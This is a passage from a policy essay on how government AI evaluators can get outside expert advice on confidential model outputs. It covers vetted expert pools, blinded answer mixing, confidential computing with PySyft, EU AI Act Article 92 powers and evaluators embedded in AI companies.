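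During a test, an expert would see only the part of the transcript they needed, preferably on a government computer that logs access. A written clause in the company's contract would authorize this, which should keep the disclosure of that company's material from violating the Trade Secrets Act. The tester could then get an answer in a day or two.

Companies might use their objections to remove the most skeptical experts from such a pool, so a contract might require them to give reasons and limit how many people they can exclude. The center also has to guess which fields it will need. If none of the pool's five virologists has worked with the virus in question, for example, the tester needs a quick way to add someone who has.

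### Questions without the identifying details

A tester with no approved expert to consult can still ask a question after removing the company's name and other revealing details. But removing too much makes the answer useless, as with the virologist who can only answer "sometimes".

Mixing the model's answer with others could hide its origin while keeping the details. Suppose the tester collects five suggestions for getting the harmless virus to grow. One comes from the unreleased model, two come from models already on sale and two come from human scientists. The virologist rates all five without knowing who or what produced them. If the five look similar enough, the virologist has a one-in-five chance of guessing which is the new model's. This also makes the rating fairer, because the virologist can't mark an answer down for coming from a machine.

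Someone at the center, probably a lawyer, would have to approve the set of answers before it went out. The expert may not have signed anything, so the disguise is the only protection against a leak, and it fails if one answer is much better than the others or has a recognizable style. The disguise also doesn't change what the tester is legally allowed to share. If a contract makes every answer confidential, sending one hidden among four others is still a disclosure, and so is sending a classified answer with its label removed. Disguising who wrote a dangerous answer doesn't make it less dangerous.

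### What confidential computing can and cannot hide

On March 27, 2026, CAISI announced a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes software for analyzing data that the owner will not hand over. The two are studying how to run rigorous evaluations when the data, the model or the test must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists commercial secrets, data protection and national security as possible reasons for confidentiality. The announcement does not address whom CAISI's testers may consult.

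OpenMined's main tool is PySyft. In a typical arrangement, the owner keeps the data on its own computer, and an outside researcher writes a program using made-up data in the same format. The owner reads the program, approves it and runs it on the real data. The researcher gets only the result, such as an average score. More elaborate methods use encryption or sealed hardware so that, for example, the government can put questions to a company's model without showing the company the questions or getting a copy of the model.

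These methods could widen access to statistical advice. An outside statistician could check the center's score calculations without reading any transcripts. METR's curve-fitting mistake was in this kind of calculation, and an expert could in principle have found it by rerunning the calculation on hidden data.

But the results can reveal secrets. Suppose a researcher learns that a model answered 31 of 50 questions correctly, then asks for the score without question 17 and gets 30 of 49. The researcher now knows that the model got question 17 right. The owner can refuse the second request or add a small random error to every score. An error of up to two points either way would keep the two scores from revealing whether the model got question 17 right, but would also make them less accurate.

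Computation also can't replace an expert's reading of an unusual answer. A virologist has to see a model's advice about a virus to decide whether it is brilliant or wrong. Software can control where the virologist reads the advice and record that they did, but it can't stop them from repeating it. Requiring the company that owns the model to approve each program can also be a problem, because the company learns what the testers are worried about and can turn down an awkward analysis.

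### Independent experts under the EU AI Act

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can use this power when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the act, or when it is investigating large-scale risks. The experts may include members of a scientific panel created under the act. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

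The European Commission chooses the experts, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the act to keep what they learn confidential, and specifically protects trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need.

Unlike CAISI, which depends on companies' goodwill, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access for an evaluation. The fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company therefore can't carry out a threat to withhold its model over an expert's involvement without risking the fine.

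This power is for investigating companies, though, not for routine testing before every release. Article 92 lets an expert do the Commission's evaluation, but that doesn't mean the expert can ask a colleague for help. An appointed computer scientist who needed a chemist might have to wait for the Commission to appoint one. The Commission could begin enforcing these rules only in August 2026, and it's unclear whether it has appointed anyone under Article 92.

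### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. An embedded evaluator would presumably see more than a tester who gets a finished model for a few weeks, perhaps including problems that appear during training. It is unclear whether these evaluators may seek advice outside their own teams.

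Evaluators would at least have the company's engineers nearby. An engineer can explain why a model produced a strange result much faster than an outsider could work it out. But an evaluator who doubts the engineer's explanation needs someone else to ask. The NSA answered Rockefeller's questions, and he still wanted advice from people who were not running the program.

A company would also have more reason to restrict an embedded evaluator's outside conversations, because the evaluator would know more of its secrets. The contract could list approved experts and give the company a short deadline for objecting to new ones. It could also let the evaluator state publicly that they asked for outside advice and the company refused. Readers of the evaluator's report would then know that part of the judgment was made without help, and the statement would reveal nothing about the model.
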